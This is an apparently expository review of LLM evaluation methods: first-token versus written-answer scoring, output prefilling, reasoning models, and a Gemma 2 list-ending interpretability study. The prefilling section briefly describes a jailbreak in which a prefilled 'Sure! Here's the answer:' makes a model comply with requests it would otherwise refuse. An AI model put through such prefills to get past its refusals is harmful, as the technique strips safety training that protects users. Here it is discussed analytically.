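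They also needed a reliable way to extract answers from text. Searching for a letter followed by a full stop classified only 55% of the survey responses correctly, so they labelled 2,070 responses by hand and fine-tuned a Mistral model on part of them. The fine-tuned model classified 99% of the held-out responses correctly. The table shows the MMLU results when the prompt asked for a single letter.

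| Model | Mismatch rate | Accuracy by text | Accuracy by first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

Average accuracy hides most of the disagreement between first-token and written answers. For Mistral 7B v0.1, the two accuracies differ by less than a point, yet the answers differ on about one question in seven. The accuracies are close because the number of questions where only the written answer is correct nearly equals the number where only the first token is correct. First-token scoring would be adequate for ranking these Mistral models on a leaderboard, but much less so for studying their answers to particular questions.

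On the survey questions, the mismatch rate for Llama 2 fell from 66.2% in the smallest model to 13.3% in the largest. Refusals were a major cause of the mismatches, though many had nothing to do with refusal. The 7B model refused up to 51.4% of these questions, either by choosing the option "Refused" or by declining in prose, which first-token scoring cannot detect. It also declined every MMLU question about moral scenarios, so its text accuracy there was zero, while first-token scoring still produced a letter for each one.

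Stricter instructions reduced the mismatch for five of the six models. Showing the format with a dummy question that ended in "Answer: C" worked worse than the strictest instruction, again for five of the six. With this example, first-token scoring gave C as Llama 2 70B's answer about 85% of the time, compared with 32% under the strict instruction. The written answers were spread more evenly. When the researchers changed the example to "Answer: A/B/C", both measures shifted towards A and B.

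In Wang, Ma and colleagues' experiment, raising the temperature lowered the mismatch rate. This is surprising because a higher temperature makes sampling pick the most probable token less often. If a response always opens with a letter, and A has a probability of 60% and B of 40%, first-token scoring always reports A, while 40% of samples give B. *Agree to Disagree?* (2025), a study of how to test models for misgendering, derives a minimum rate of this kind of disagreement from how dominant the most probable token is. In Wang, Ma and colleagues' experiment, the refusal rate also fell as the temperature rose, which may have outweighed the effect of sampling.

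### Changing the order and wording

Wang, Hu and colleagues then asked which measure is more robust to irrelevant changes in the question. They tested two sizes of Llama 2, Mistral 7B v0.2 and Google's Gemma 7B on MMLU. Gemma had the highest mismatch rate, 56.8%, and the largest accuracy gap, scoring 50.8% by text and 30.2% by first token.

The researchers introduced typos, swapped words and shuffled the options, then calculated the entropy of the answers. Entropy is 0 bits if the answer never changes and 2 bits if the answers are spread evenly over four options. Shuffling the options had the largest effect. For Llama 2 7B, the entropy was 1.04 bits for first-token answers and 0.68 for text answers. For Gemma, it was 0.87 and 0.56. For Mistral, whose responses usually did begin with the letter, both were 0.52. When the researchers added three options such as "I don't know", up to nearly 70%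 of first-token answers changed in the Llama and Gemma models.

A method called PriDe estimates how much a model favours each letter regardless of content and removes that preference from the first-token probabilities. For Gemma and Llama 2 7B, the text answers were still less biased than the corrected first-token answers. The researchers also tried reading a later token, since Llama 2 opens with a space and Gemma usually with "Answer:". This made the scores slightly more robust, but still less robust than the text answers.

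However, consistency is a weak test of validity. On the 895 moral-scenario questions, Llama 2 7B's text answers showed no letter bias because all of them were refusals. Text scores also contain errors. *Look at the Text* reports a text accuracy of 43.1% for Llama 2 7B, two points higher than *My Answer is C* does, though both report a first-token accuracy of 34.9%. The difference must come from the generated answers or how they were classified.

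A larger comparison on newer models supports the robustness finding. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) simulated 32 million answers to political surveys with ten open models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families. They varied the order and labelling of the options and used Fleiss's kappa to measure how well the answers agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement and about 0 is chance. For models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, kappa was 0.27 with first-token scoring and 0.76 when the model wrote freely and then classified its own response.

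### Two failures at the first token

*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways the first token can mislead. In *misalignment*, the model's most probable first token is outside the answer set, as in "I believe the answer is A". In *misinterpretation*, that token is a valid letter but is used as an ordinary word, as in "A possible answer could be C".

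Misalignment is easy to measure by checking whether the top-ranked first token in the whole vocabulary is an answer letter. On MMLU, a letter ranked first for 85.9% of questions with Qwen-2-7B, 10.7% with Phi-4-14B and 9.5% with Llama-3.1-8B. A letter never ranked first with Gemma-2-9B, which always opened with "The". These models are all newer than Llama 2, so better training did not remove the problem. It seems to depend mostly on how each model tends to phrase its answers.

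Misinterpretation is harder to detect because the output looks valid. The probability of "A" as a first token includes both responses that choose option A and responses that merely begin with the article "A", and a single forward pass cannot separate them. Among the usual four letters, this affects only A, so it could contribute to the preference for A that many studies report.

### Turning 3% into 80%

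First-token scoring always returns a letter, even when every letter is improbable. Many studies also renormalise, dividing each letter's probability by the letters' total probability $M$, to report a probability for each option. In this invented example, the model assigns a high probability to a conversational opening.

| First token | Raw probability | Renormalised over the letters |
|---|---|---|
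| Sure | 62% | – |
| The | 25% | – |
| All other non-letters | 10% | – |
| A | 0.3% | 10% |
| B | 0.2% | 6.7% |
| C | 2.4% | 80% |
| D | 0.1% | 3.3% |

The last column looks like a confident choice of C, but it describes only the 3% of responses that open with a letter. The other 97% might reach any answer. Suppose that an opening letter is always the final answer. The rate at which sampled responses choose C then satisfies

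$$p_{\text{C}} \;\le\; P(\text{answer is C}) \;\le\; p_{\text{C}} + (1-M)$$

which here means anything from 2.4% to 99.4%. If the letters had 98% of the probability instead, with C still at 80% after renormalisation, the rate would lie between 78.4% and 80.4%. Publishing $M$ next to the renormalised figures would let readers calculate this range. Renormalising discards the same information as the logit difference, which also leaves out how likely either candidate is to appear.

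The choice between raw and renormalised probabilities can reverse a conclusion about a model's confidence. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) calculated calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, both ways for five small open models. The two versions differed by 0.149 on average. In the most extreme case, Mistral-7B on a sentiment test with a prompt that changed the output format, the error was 0.891 with raw probabilities and 0.066 after renormalising. Karmakar and Chatterjee prefer the renormalised version for comparing studies. This makes sense if the question is how well the model discriminates between the options, but renormalised probabilities do not give the frequency of each answer in generated text.

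Commercial interfaces often return only the 20 most probable tokens, so some answer letters may be missing. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026), which simulates survey answers from different countries, gives each missing letter an equal share of the remaining probability, capped at the lowest probability among the observed letters. If no letter appears in the top 20, it assigns every option the same probability. This result can't be distinguished from that of a model that does give every option equal probability, even though the data contain no information about which options the model favours.

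The ranking of the letters can be accurate even when their total probability is low. On SciQ, a set of science questions, a letter was the most probable first token for Llama-3.1-8B only 2.4% of the time, yet the highest-ranked letter was correct for 97.1% of questions. Confirming that the ranking is accurate in a given case requires comparing it with the model's written answers or with known answers.

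### Asking for reasoning but scoring the letter

Evaluators sometimes ask a model to reason but still score its first token. In *Reasoning Instructions Can Break Answer Decoding in Vision-Language Models*, Li, Qiu and Xu (2026) tested this on 4,241 science questions with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which takes images and text. First-token accuracy was 80.8% with a plain prompt. It fell to 45.5% when they added "Let me think step by step." and still scored the letters immediately, and the model ranked A highest for 94% of questions. Shuffling the options' contents barely changed this pattern.

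When the model wrote out its reasoning, its accuracy was 75.2%. Li and colleagues counted 215 responses without a recognisable answer as errors, which could account for most of the remaining gap between this accuracy and the plain prompt's. A linear probe reached 78.9% on the activations at the position where reading the answer from the letters had failed, so those activations still contained information about the answer.

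Renormalising could not fix the letter scores because the ranking among the letters had changed too. On the questions with images, the letters' total probability was about 1.5 billionths with the reasoning instruction. It was only about 14 times larger with the plain prompt, which still gave 83% accuracy on the same questions. The reasoning instruction lowered the same model's accuracy by 54 points on a test about diagrams but raised it by 6 points on MMBench, another image test.

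Karmakar and Chatterjee found a similar collapse in text-only models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Their default scorer took the first character of the generated text as the answer, so when a response began with reasoning, it scored the first letter of a word such as "Let" or "First". On a set of science exam questions, average accuracy was 79.6% with ordinary prompts and 14.2% when the prompt asked for reasoning, well below the 25% expected from guessing. Most of the written answers were still correct, and searching the same responses for phrases such as "Final answer:" brought measured accuracy back to 75.5%. Appending "Final answer:" to the written reasoning and having the model produce one more letter brought it to 80.8%.

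### Output prefilling

The "Final answer:" repair is a form of output prefilling, in which the evaluator writes the opening words of the response and the model continues from them. Cappelletti and colleagues insert "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" at the start of the response and read the letter probabilities as usual. They borrowed the idea from attacks on safety training, in which a prefilled "Sure! Here's the answer:" leads a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse.

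They tested eight open models on 14 question sets. Average gains over ordinary first-token scoring ranged from 1.8 points for Ministral-8B to 25.9 for Gemma-2-9B. The table shows some of the MMLU results.

| Model | Letter is the top token: before | After | First-token accuracy: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.5% | 99.3% | 63.1% | 68.4% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 85.9% | 97.0% | 68.9% | 69.1% |
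| Gemma-2-9B | 0% | 99.2% | 33.9% | 72.1% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.7% | 41.2% | 76.4% | 79.7% |

Prefilling usually helped more than prompting the model to give only the option letter, which sometimes lowered accuracy. It also appeared to reduce misinterpretation. For Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, the published ratios imply that about 42 different tokens followed an opening letter without prefilling and about 5 with it, even though prefilling produced ten times as many opening letters. This evidence is indirect because "C." and "C)" count as different continuations but mean the same thing.

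Prefilling did not always help. It cut Gemma-7B's accuracy on a moral-judgement test from 77.5% to 64.3%, and on a test of social reasoning it made Ministral-8B less likely to start with a letter (71.5%, down from 94.3%). Some of the published figures also look unreliable. The default prefix, one of ten that the researchers compared, gave Zephyr-7B 87.3% on a reading test. The reported average for the ten prefixes is 73.4% with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, which is impossible if one of them scored 87.3%. Phi-4's figures have the opposite discrepancy, so the two models' results were probably swapped in one set of figures.

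### Repair or a different behaviour?

Prefilling measures $p(\text{C}\mid x, \text{prefix})$, the chance of C after an opening that the evaluator chose. This equals the chance that the model's own response gives C as its answer only if the imposed opening doesn't affect the answer. Cappelletti and colleagues offer some evidence that the opening often has no effect. On most of their tests, prefilled accuracy was similar to or higher than the accuracy of freely written responses. But the two methods can have similar accuracy and still give different answers to many questions, as happened with Mistral 7B v0.1. Higher prefilled accuracy also means that some prefilled answers differ from the written ones. A direct test would compare the two answers to each question.

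The opening clearly matters in two cases. The first is when the model would otherwise refuse. A prefix that announces an answer can remove the refusal, which is why attackers use it. A prefilled survey would then attribute opinions to a model that declines to express them to users. The second is when the model needs to work through a problem. On MathQA and the harder of two sets of science exam questions, prefilled scores were noticeably lower than free-response scores when Llama-3.1-70B extracted the written answers.

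*Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) shows the effect of reasoning more clearly, using problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. When the model's full reasoning was kept, accuracy was nearly the same whether the answer was prefilled with a fixed opening such as "Thus, the answer is" or the model continued freely. Without the reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1 solved 46.3% of the problems when it could continue freely and none when it had to complete the fixed opening. The fixed opening prevented the model from working out the solution again, as it could when continuing freely. Prefilling is therefore a reasonable fix once a model has finished reasoning, but before that it measures a different behaviour, answering without working out the solution.

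For survey simulation, even the practical benefit is doubtful. Ahnert and colleagues put "My answer is" before the scored token and compared the results with real people's answers. Agreement improved significantly on one of four surveys and worsened significantly on another. Making the model write a complete option in a fixed format improved agreement on three.

If an application forces the model to begin its answer with a fixed phrase, the probability measured after that phrase is the quantity of interest, so using it needs no further justification.

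### Models that reason before answering

A reasoning model begins by writing a long passage of working, so its first token is almost never an answer. Ahnert and colleagues read the letter probabilities immediately after this passage for two Qwen 3 models. Token-based methods still produced more invalid answers with reasoning models than with others. Even a valid reading applies only to the reasoning that came before it. If $r$ is a sampled passage of reasoning and the model then answers with a letter, the overall rate is an average over such passages:

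$$P(\text{answer is C}\mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{r}\big[\,p(\text{C}\mid x, r)\,\big]$$

One sampled passage of reasoning may lead to C with near certainty while the next leads to B, so a 99% probability for C after a single passage is weak evidence of how often the model answers C. A different sampling temperature could produce different reasoning and therefore different logits. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which measures option probabilities at successive steps, argues that sampling settings do not affect its results because it analyses logits, but this holds only for a fixed passage.

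Other researchers remove the reasoning or interrupt it. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) inserts an empty reasoning section and uses the next token to predict whether the response will be boilerplate. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) ends the reasoning early and opens an answer field, using the wording that most often made the model give a letter at once. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) similarly records the most probable answer at each step. These readings show what a model would answer if stopped there. They can help locate where an answer stabilises, but the model may still change its answer if it is left to continue.

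Many closed models do not allow any of these measurements. *MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning about fables, obtained the top 20 token probabilities for GPT-4o, which consistently included the answer letters. It could not obtain probabilities for Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude 3.5 or the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, so it could score only their generated output.

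## List endings in Gemma 2

The length of a list depends on a series of choices, whereas a multiple-choice answer can be a single letter. In a five-item list, the model continued after each of the first four items and stopped after the fifth. In October 2024, a researcher published a study of how Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, ends its lists. The study used a proxy to find internal features that seemed to matter for stopping, then removed those features and generated new lists. It therefore reports results for both a proxy and the sampled behaviour, which is unusual for an exploratory project of this size.

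### Short, long and unspecified lists

The researcher used the instruction-tuned version of the model and had GPT-4o suggest 23 topics, such as vegetables, countries and movies. Three prompt templates asked for "a short list", "a long list" or just "a list", and told the model to give only the names. Without that instruction, the model tended to add a description to each item. The researcher sampled five completions per topic at a temperature of 0.8. The study also reports using "top-k 0.9", but top-k takes a whole number, so this was presumably top-p 0.9.

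| Request | Average number of items | Blank tokens near the end |
|---|---|---|
| Short list | about 5 | common |
| Long list | about 30 | scarce |
| List, length unspecified | about 10 | not reported |

These averages are approximate, and a few unusually long or short lists skew them. Most of the analysis uses the short-list template.

Lists suit this kind of work because the model's vocabulary is large enough for most items to fit into one token. *Gemma 2* (2024), Google's technical report, gives its size as 256,000 entries, about five times that of GPT-2. A typical line consists of a hyphen, an item and a line break. The items that needed more than one token included cities, countries and oceans.

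In the short lists, the model usually inserted a blank token before the final line break, which is invisible once the text is displayed. For some topics it did so after the last few items, not just the last, and higher temperatures produced more blanks before the end. The researcher speculated that this pattern came from post-training but had no evidence for it.

To test how the requested length affected the model's predictions, the researcher took finished lists, swapped "short" and "long" in the prompt without changing the list, and measured the entropy of the next-token distribution at the end of each item. For short lists with their original prompt, entropy rose gradually, with a slight further increase near the end. When the prompt said "long" instead, entropy stayed flat until it rose at the last item. For long lists, entropy also rose gradually with the original prompt, but it spiked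 when the prompt said "short".

One adjective in the prompt therefore changes predictions many tokens later. The researcher suggested that the model assigned a low probability to ending a short list when the prompt specified a long one. Entropy cannot confirm this because it doesn't show which outcome is more likely. In a two-way choice, a 10% chance of stopping and a 90% chance both give 0.47 bits. Measuring the probability of stopping at the same positions would have distinguished the two cases.

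### From stop probabilities to list length

Let $N$ be the number of items in a sampled list, and let $h_n$ be the stop probability after item $n$, the chance that a list ends there given that it has reached $n$ items. For a list to have exactly $n$ items, the model must continue after every earlier item and then stop:

$$P(N=n)=h_n\prod_{i=1}^{n-1}(1-h_i)$$

If every list ends eventually, the average length is

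$$\mathbb{E}[N]=1+\sum_{n\ge 1}\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-h_i)$$

Each $h_n$ is an average over all the lists that reach $n$ items, so estimating it requires sampling. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) proves that drawing the next token is equivalent to stopping with the probability of EOS and otherwise drawing one of the other tokens from their rescaled probabilities. This justifies treating stopping as a separate choice.

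If the stop probability $h$ is the same after every item, the average list length is $1/h$. For example, $h = 0.2$ gives an average of 5 items. The log-odds of 0.2 are −1.39, and lowering them by 1 reduces $h$ to 0.084 and raises the average to about 12 items.

Real lists don't seem to have a constant stop probability. A constant 20% would end a fifth of lists after one item, whereas the study's short lists had similar lengths across topics. If the stop probability is instead 1% after each of the first three items, 10% after the fourth, 80% after the fifth and 90% from then on, the average is again about 5 items, but the same change in log-odds has a much smaller effect.

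| Stop probabilities | Average length | After lowering every log-odds by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% after every item | 5.0 | 11.9 |
| Rising steeply around the fifth item | 5.0 | 5.4 |

A change in logits at one position doesn't determine how much longer the lists become. Two features could change the stop logit equally but have very different effects on item counts if they act at different points in the list, or if the model is nearly certain to stop at one point but not at another.

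### When decoding removes the option to stop

Top-p sampling can discard the stop token when its probability falls too low. Suppose the stop probability is a constant 0.2 and the only alternative to stopping is a new hyphen. With a temperature of 1 and a top-p threshold of 0.9, the hyphen's probability of 0.8 is below the threshold, so the decoder keeps both options. If the stop log-odds drop by 1, the hyphen's probability rises to 0.916, which is above the threshold. The decoder then discards the stop token, and a list that would have averaged 12 items under plain sampling never ends.

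The study's temperature of 0.8 raises this threshold. In a two-token choice, the decoder would discard the stop token whenever its original probability was below about 14.7%. This assumes that the software applies the temperature before truncating, as is usual. An ablation that lowers the stop probability from 20% to 16% would make lists somewhat longer. One that lowers it to 14% would prevent the list from stopping at that point, and any larger reduction would have no further effect on the text.

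The same filter applies to the blank token. If only a blank or a line break can follow an item, a logit difference of more than 1.76 in either direction makes the choice certain under these settings. Changes beyond that point affect the proxy but not the choice.

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020) proved in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* that greedy decoding, top-k and top-p sampling can all produce endless text from a model whose plain samples always end. Plain samples always end if the probability of EOS never falls below some positive number $\xi$, because the chance that a text is still going after $t$ steps is then at most $(1-\xi)^t$, which shrinks to zero. Gemma 2 meets this condition because it limits its final logits to between −30 and 30. With a vocabulary of 256,000, its minimum EOS probability is about $3\times10^{-32}$ under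 plain sampling, though truncated decoding removes this minimum. The minimum is too small to matter in practice, but it means that no ablation could make endless lists certain under plain sampling.

When Welleck and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and decoded greedily, 37.9% of the continuations had not ended after 500 tokens. Truncated sampling produced fewer unfinished continuations than greedy decoding. In a simple recurrent network, 12.35% of greedy continuations had not ended after 1,500 tokens, compared with 0.06% for top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.2 and none for plain sampling. Welleck and colleagues also proposed versions of top-k and top-p that always keep EOS among the candidates. Repeating the list experiment with one of these versions would show how much of an ablation's effect comes from the model and how much from the cutoff.

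### Two proxies for the end of a list

The Gemma study considered two logit differences. One compares the token that ends the response with a new hyphen, measured at the line break after an item. The researcher called this the most natural choice but rejected it in favour of the difference between a blank and a line break, measured at the item itself:

$$\Delta_{\text{blank}} = z_{\text{blank}} - z_{\text{line break}}$$

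This was because the blank comes before the final line break and may influence whether the list stops. A measurement taken at the line break would miss whatever produced the blank.

This is a reasonable concern, but measuring the blank alone has the reverse problem, since it leaves out what happens at the line break. Both steps contribute to the stop probability. Let $b$ be the chance that a blank follows the item. Let $s_1$ be the chance of stopping after the next line break if there is a blank, and $s_0$ the chance if there isn't. Then

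$$h = b\,s_1 + (1-b)\,s_0$$

The blank proxy tracks $b$, but the effect of $b$ on stopping depends on the gap between $s_1$ and $s_0$. Suppose $s_1$ is 95% and $s_0$ is 60%, and an ablation cuts $b$ from 90% to 10%. If a blank and a line break are the only options, $\Delta_{\text{blank}}$ falls from +2.2 to −2.2, which looks like a complete reversal, but the stop probability falls only from 91.5% to 63.5%. If $s_1$ and $s_0$ were equal, the stop probability would not change.

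The study reports neither quantity. Both are easy to measure by adding a line break to a half-written list, with and without a blank, and calculating the probability of stopping in each case. These measurements would need to be repeated after each ablation, because an ablation can change $s_1$ and $s_0$ as well as $b$.

A strong correlation between blanks and endings would not show that blanks cause lists to end. Imagine 100 lists that all end after exactly five items, with a blank after 5% of the first four items and 90% of the fifth. There are then 20 blanks in the middle of lists and 90 at the end, so 82% of items followed by a blank are the last in their list, compared with fewer than 3% of other items. A classifier could therefore predict endings well from blanks. But if stopping depends only on the number of items, an ablation that removes every blank leaves all 100 lists at five items.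 An attribution based on $\Delta_{\text{blank}}$ would still give a high score to the features that produce the blank.

In the study's data, long lists contain few blanks but still end. The blank is therefore not necessary for ending a list in general, though it might still help to end short ones. For the same reason, $\Delta_{\text{blank}}$ cannot be compared between templates as a measure of how close a list is to its end.

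Medicine has long faced this problem. Trials that wait for deaths or heart attacks are slow and expensive, so researchers often measure a surrogate endpoint instead, such as cholesterol or tumour size. Fleming and DeMets (1996) warned in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* that "A correlate does not a surrogate make". A valid surrogate must capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome, which is much harder to show than a correlation.

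Their best-known example concerns irregular heartbeats. Patients with ventricular arrhythmia had almost four times the usual risk of dying from cardiac complications, and three drugs suppressed the arrhythmia effectively. More than 200,000 people a year in the United States were taking them before a trial tested whether the drugs saved lives. The trial randomised patients whose arrhythmia the drugs could suppress, so the surrogate had already improved with treatment. For two of the drugs, 63 of 755 treated patients died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

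Fleming and DeMets describe several ways a surrogate can fail. It may be a by-product of the disease, as the blank would be in the example of the 100 lists. The outcome may also have causes that bypass the surrogate, or the treatment may have side effects unrelated to the surrogate. If an ablation disrupted the model enough to make it repeat itself, the repetition would be such a side effect, since the lists would get longer whether or not the blank mattered.

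They still recommend surrogates for early screening, to decide which treatments deserve a full trial. In much the same way, the Gemma study used the logit difference to select features, then tested those features by counting the items in new samples. This is a sound design that limits the damage a poor proxy can do. A poor proxy would make the search miss important features or select irrelevant ones, but it could not by itself make the lists longer.

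### Finding features behind the blank

The researcher first applied the logit lens, comparing the scores for the blank and the line break after each layer. The difference grew as the list went on and first became clearly positive at the fifth item. Layers 20 to 26, the last part of the network, seemed to matter most. Short lists averaged about five items, so the proxy at least changed sign at about the right place.

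Gemma 2 complicates this calculation slightly. After the last layer, the model limits each logit with the formula

$$z \leftarrow 30\tanh(z/30)$$

Logits of 20 and 15 become 17.5 and 13.9, so the difference shrinks from 5 to 3.6. If a component adds 5 to both original logits, the final difference shrinks further, to 3.0, so an equal boost to both tokens no longer cancels out. The formula preserves the tokens' ranking, but contributions read from the residual stream do not add up exactly to the final logit difference.

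To look for specific features, the researcher used Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs for Gemma 2. The researcher chose ten SAEs with about 16,000 features each, five for attention outputs (layers 2, 7, 14, 18 and 22) and five for the residual stream (layers 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20). Memory limited the choice, because the model and two SAEs filled a consumer graphics card when gradients were enabled. The researcher then used gradient-based attribution to estimate how much each feature at each token position contributed to $\Delta_{\text{blank}}$ just before the end of the list.

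Some important features appeared throughout the dataset and others only for certain topics. The study lists a few hand-picked examples. According to their published descriptions, a feature in attention layer 2 responds to the word "short", one in residual layer 10 to quantities such as "three" and "four", and one in residual layer 20 to repeated elements in a text. Others concern punctuation and formatting. One important feature in residual layer 0 supposedly detects the word "sign", which has no obvious connection to lists. The researcher cautioned that features may behave differently on this dataset than their descriptions suggest.

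*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) trained its SAEs for the 2B model on the base version, using text like that in the model's pretraining data, whereas the list study used the instruction-tuned version. It released SAEs for an instruction-tuned model only in the 9B size. It also excluded activations at EOS tokens from training. The features may transfer well enough to the instruction-tuned 2B model, but we can't assume they do for behaviour that instruction tuning probably shaped, such as how to end a response.

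### Removing five features and sampling again

For each list and each SAE, the researcher took the five (position, feature) pairs with the highest attribution, set those features to zero and generated new text. The table gives the average change in the number of items. The third column is the original average of about 5 plus this change, and the last column is the constant stop probability that would produce this new average under plain sampling.

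| Where the five features were | Change in items | Approximate new length | Equivalent constant stop probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, layer 2 | +3.27 | 8.3 | 12.1% |
| Attention, layer 7 | +1.98 | 7.0 | 14.3% |
| Attention, layer 14 | +1.96 | 7.0 | 14.4% |
| Attention, layer 18 | +0.72 | 5.7 | 17.5% |
| Attention, layer 22 | +0.99 | 6.0 | 16.7% |
| Residual stream, layer 0 | +22.22 | 27.2 | 3.7% |
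| Residual stream, layer 7 | +7.10 | 12.1 | 8.3% |

All seven ablations lengthened the lists, which is evidence that the proxy identified relevant components. The increases varied greatly in size, and the researcher classed those of less than one item as ineffective, which included the ablations of attention layers 18 and 22.

Ablation has the largest effects in early layers, although the logit lens had pointed to the last layers. These results are compatible because the logit lens shows where the preference for a blank becomes readable, while ablation shows where removing information changes the text. Information about the requested length has to enter near the start of the network, and later layers may already hold several copies of it.

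The effects also differ by topic. Averaged over the seven SAEs, lists of languages grew by 10.0 items and lists of inventions by 9.5, but lists of famous scientists grew by only 0.5 and lists of flower types by 0.4. The average over all topics was 5.5 items. Residual layer 0 accounts for 58% of the total increase across the seven SAEs, and the other six average only 2.7 items. The published averages don't show whether several ablations worked for a given topic or only the one in layer 0.

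The researcher described the outcome of five edits as "full elimination" of list ending. This is clearly too strong for six of the seven SAEs, where the lists averaged 6 to 12 items. It is doubtful even for layer 0, where the average of 27 items implies a much lower stop probability, but not zero, unless a length limit cut the lists off. That average could mean that most lists end normally after 20 or 30 items, or that some end early and the rest would continue forever without a length limit.

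Telling these apart would require the share of lists still running at a stated token limit, which Welleck and colleagues reported for GPT-2. The study gives neither the limit nor the share. Truncation makes the share more important. When only two tokens are plausible, the study's settings leave the stop token with a probability of either zero or more than 10%, so a constant 3.7% could not occur. Lists of 27 items would then require the decoder to exclude the stop token at many line breaks and allow it at others. When more than two tokens are plausible, lower stop probabilities can remain after truncation.

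In early experiments, the researcher found that setting attention-head outputs to zero could keep lists from ending but made the model repeat the same items in a loop. A list that is long because of looping doesn't show that the model has lost a normal way of stopping. The researcher therefore also recorded the number of repeated items, the number of tokens and the Shannon index, a diversity measure that increases when a topic's lists contain more distinct items in more equal proportions.

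The published tables include only the Shannon index and the number of items. For layer 0, the index rose by 0.63. If it uses natural logarithms, the effective number of different items on a topic grew by a factor of about 1.9, while the lists became more than five times longer. Much of the added text therefore repeated names that the pool already contained. The repeats could come from loops within a list, or from five completions that each gave the same 27 vegetables. The count of repeated items would show which explanation is right.

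### A stopping mechanism or the word "short"?

The researcher noticed that the top five features in residual layer 0 were closely related to the word "short" in the prompt. Layer 0 is the first transformer block, so the vector at that word's position still mostly represents the word and its immediate context. Removing these features may do little more than keep the requested length from reaching the rest of the model.

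That would be a finding about how Gemma processes an instruction. A mechanism for stopping would also have to do something like track the items so far and raise the chance of ending the response when there are enough. Deleting the word "short" from the prompt also makes lists longer, but it doesn't remove the model's ability to end a list. The same doubt applies to the largest effect among the attention SAEs because of the feature for "short" in attention layer 2.

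Prompts that specified no length gave about 10 items, but the layer-0 ablation gave about 27, close to the 30 for "long". This doesn't quite fit the idea that the ablation simply erases the word. Setting the features to zero may leave a vector that still indicates a request about size but no longer indicates "short", or the ablation may damage the model and cause repetition. The study doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

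Replacing "short" with a neutral adjective would show the effect of removing the information that word carries while keeping the prompt's structure. Applying the ablation to prompts without "short" would test whether the features have any role in stopping when that word is absent. In a third test, the model could process the instruction and generate three items normally, with the intervention applied only at later positions. It is unclear from the study's description whether generation restarted after the prompt or continued a partial list. This matters because the position of an item in the old list may hold different text in a new one.

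The study also does not compare ablating the selected features with ablating five random ones, and it reports no run with the SAE in place and all its features intact. Lieberum and colleagues measure how much the language model's loss increases when an SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation. If the software made that replacement here, some of the change in list length could come from reconstruction error. A gain of 0.72 items is hard to interpret without knowing how ablating random features changes list length. A gain of 22 items is less likely to be a generic effect of interfering with the model, but it still needs that comparison.

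Inconsistencies in the published account add some uncertainty. The study has two write-ups, and the shorter one prints the long-list template with the word "short", which would make it identical to the short-list template. Both list residual layers 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 as selected, but report ablation results only for layers 0 and 7. The +7.10 reported for layer 7 could be a mislabelled result for layer 5, or layer 7 could be missing from the list. The researcher acknowledged that the work had not found a concrete mechanism and that restricted sampling or steering vectors could also prevent lists from ending.

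### Measuring the stop token directly

The rejected proxy, which compares stopping with writing a new hyphen, is closer to the behaviour of interest. If the model chooses only between those two tokens at temperature 1, the proxy equals the log-odds of stopping at a given line break. But it can still mislead if researchers measure it on text that the altered model would not have written.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *To Reason but Not to Stop*, found a clear example in reasoning models that they had pruned by setting a share of the weights to zero, so that the models needed less compute to run. They fed the pruned model correct solutions from the original and, at the point where the original had stopped reasoning, measured the probability of the token that ends the reasoning. For a 7-billion-parameter model with half its weights removed, this probability averaged 0.998 on problems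 from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. Judged by this proxy, pruning had not damaged the model's ability to stop.

When the same pruned model generated its own text, 42.5% of its responses to those problems did not finish their reasoning within 16,384 tokens. Raising the limit to 65,536 tokens reduced this to 12.5%, but accuracy barely changed. With 60% of the weights removed, the higher limit hardly helped, although the probability on replayed solutions was still 0.957. The pruned models often looped and never reached text like the original's ending, where the stop token would have been likely.

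An ablated Gemma that repeats vegetables could fail in the same way. Its stop probability might be normal after the original list of five, even though its own list never reaches a similar state. An ablation could also lower the stop probability on the original list but lead to new items after which stopping is likely. Both proxies therefore need checking on newly generated text. The renewed sampling is the most informative part of the study because the item count already includes these effects.

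An accurate measure of when a model stops may reveal little about why. In *Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models*, Dräger (2026) trained small networks to copy a sequence of eight symbols two, three or four times and then produce EOS. He measured the EOS margin, which is the score of EOS minus the highest score of any other token. The margin is negative throughout copying and becomes positive when the network stops. But the network's internal state differs with the requested number of copies long before the margin changes sign.

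Dräger tested this by editing the state between two copies, after the network had read the instruction. He shifted it towards the state that normally occurs with one fewer copy left. The network then stopped one copy earlier, and the entire output was correct for 94.4% of new sequences. This is stronger evidence about stopping than the layer-0 ablation, because the intervention changes what the network has left to do without changing the original instruction.

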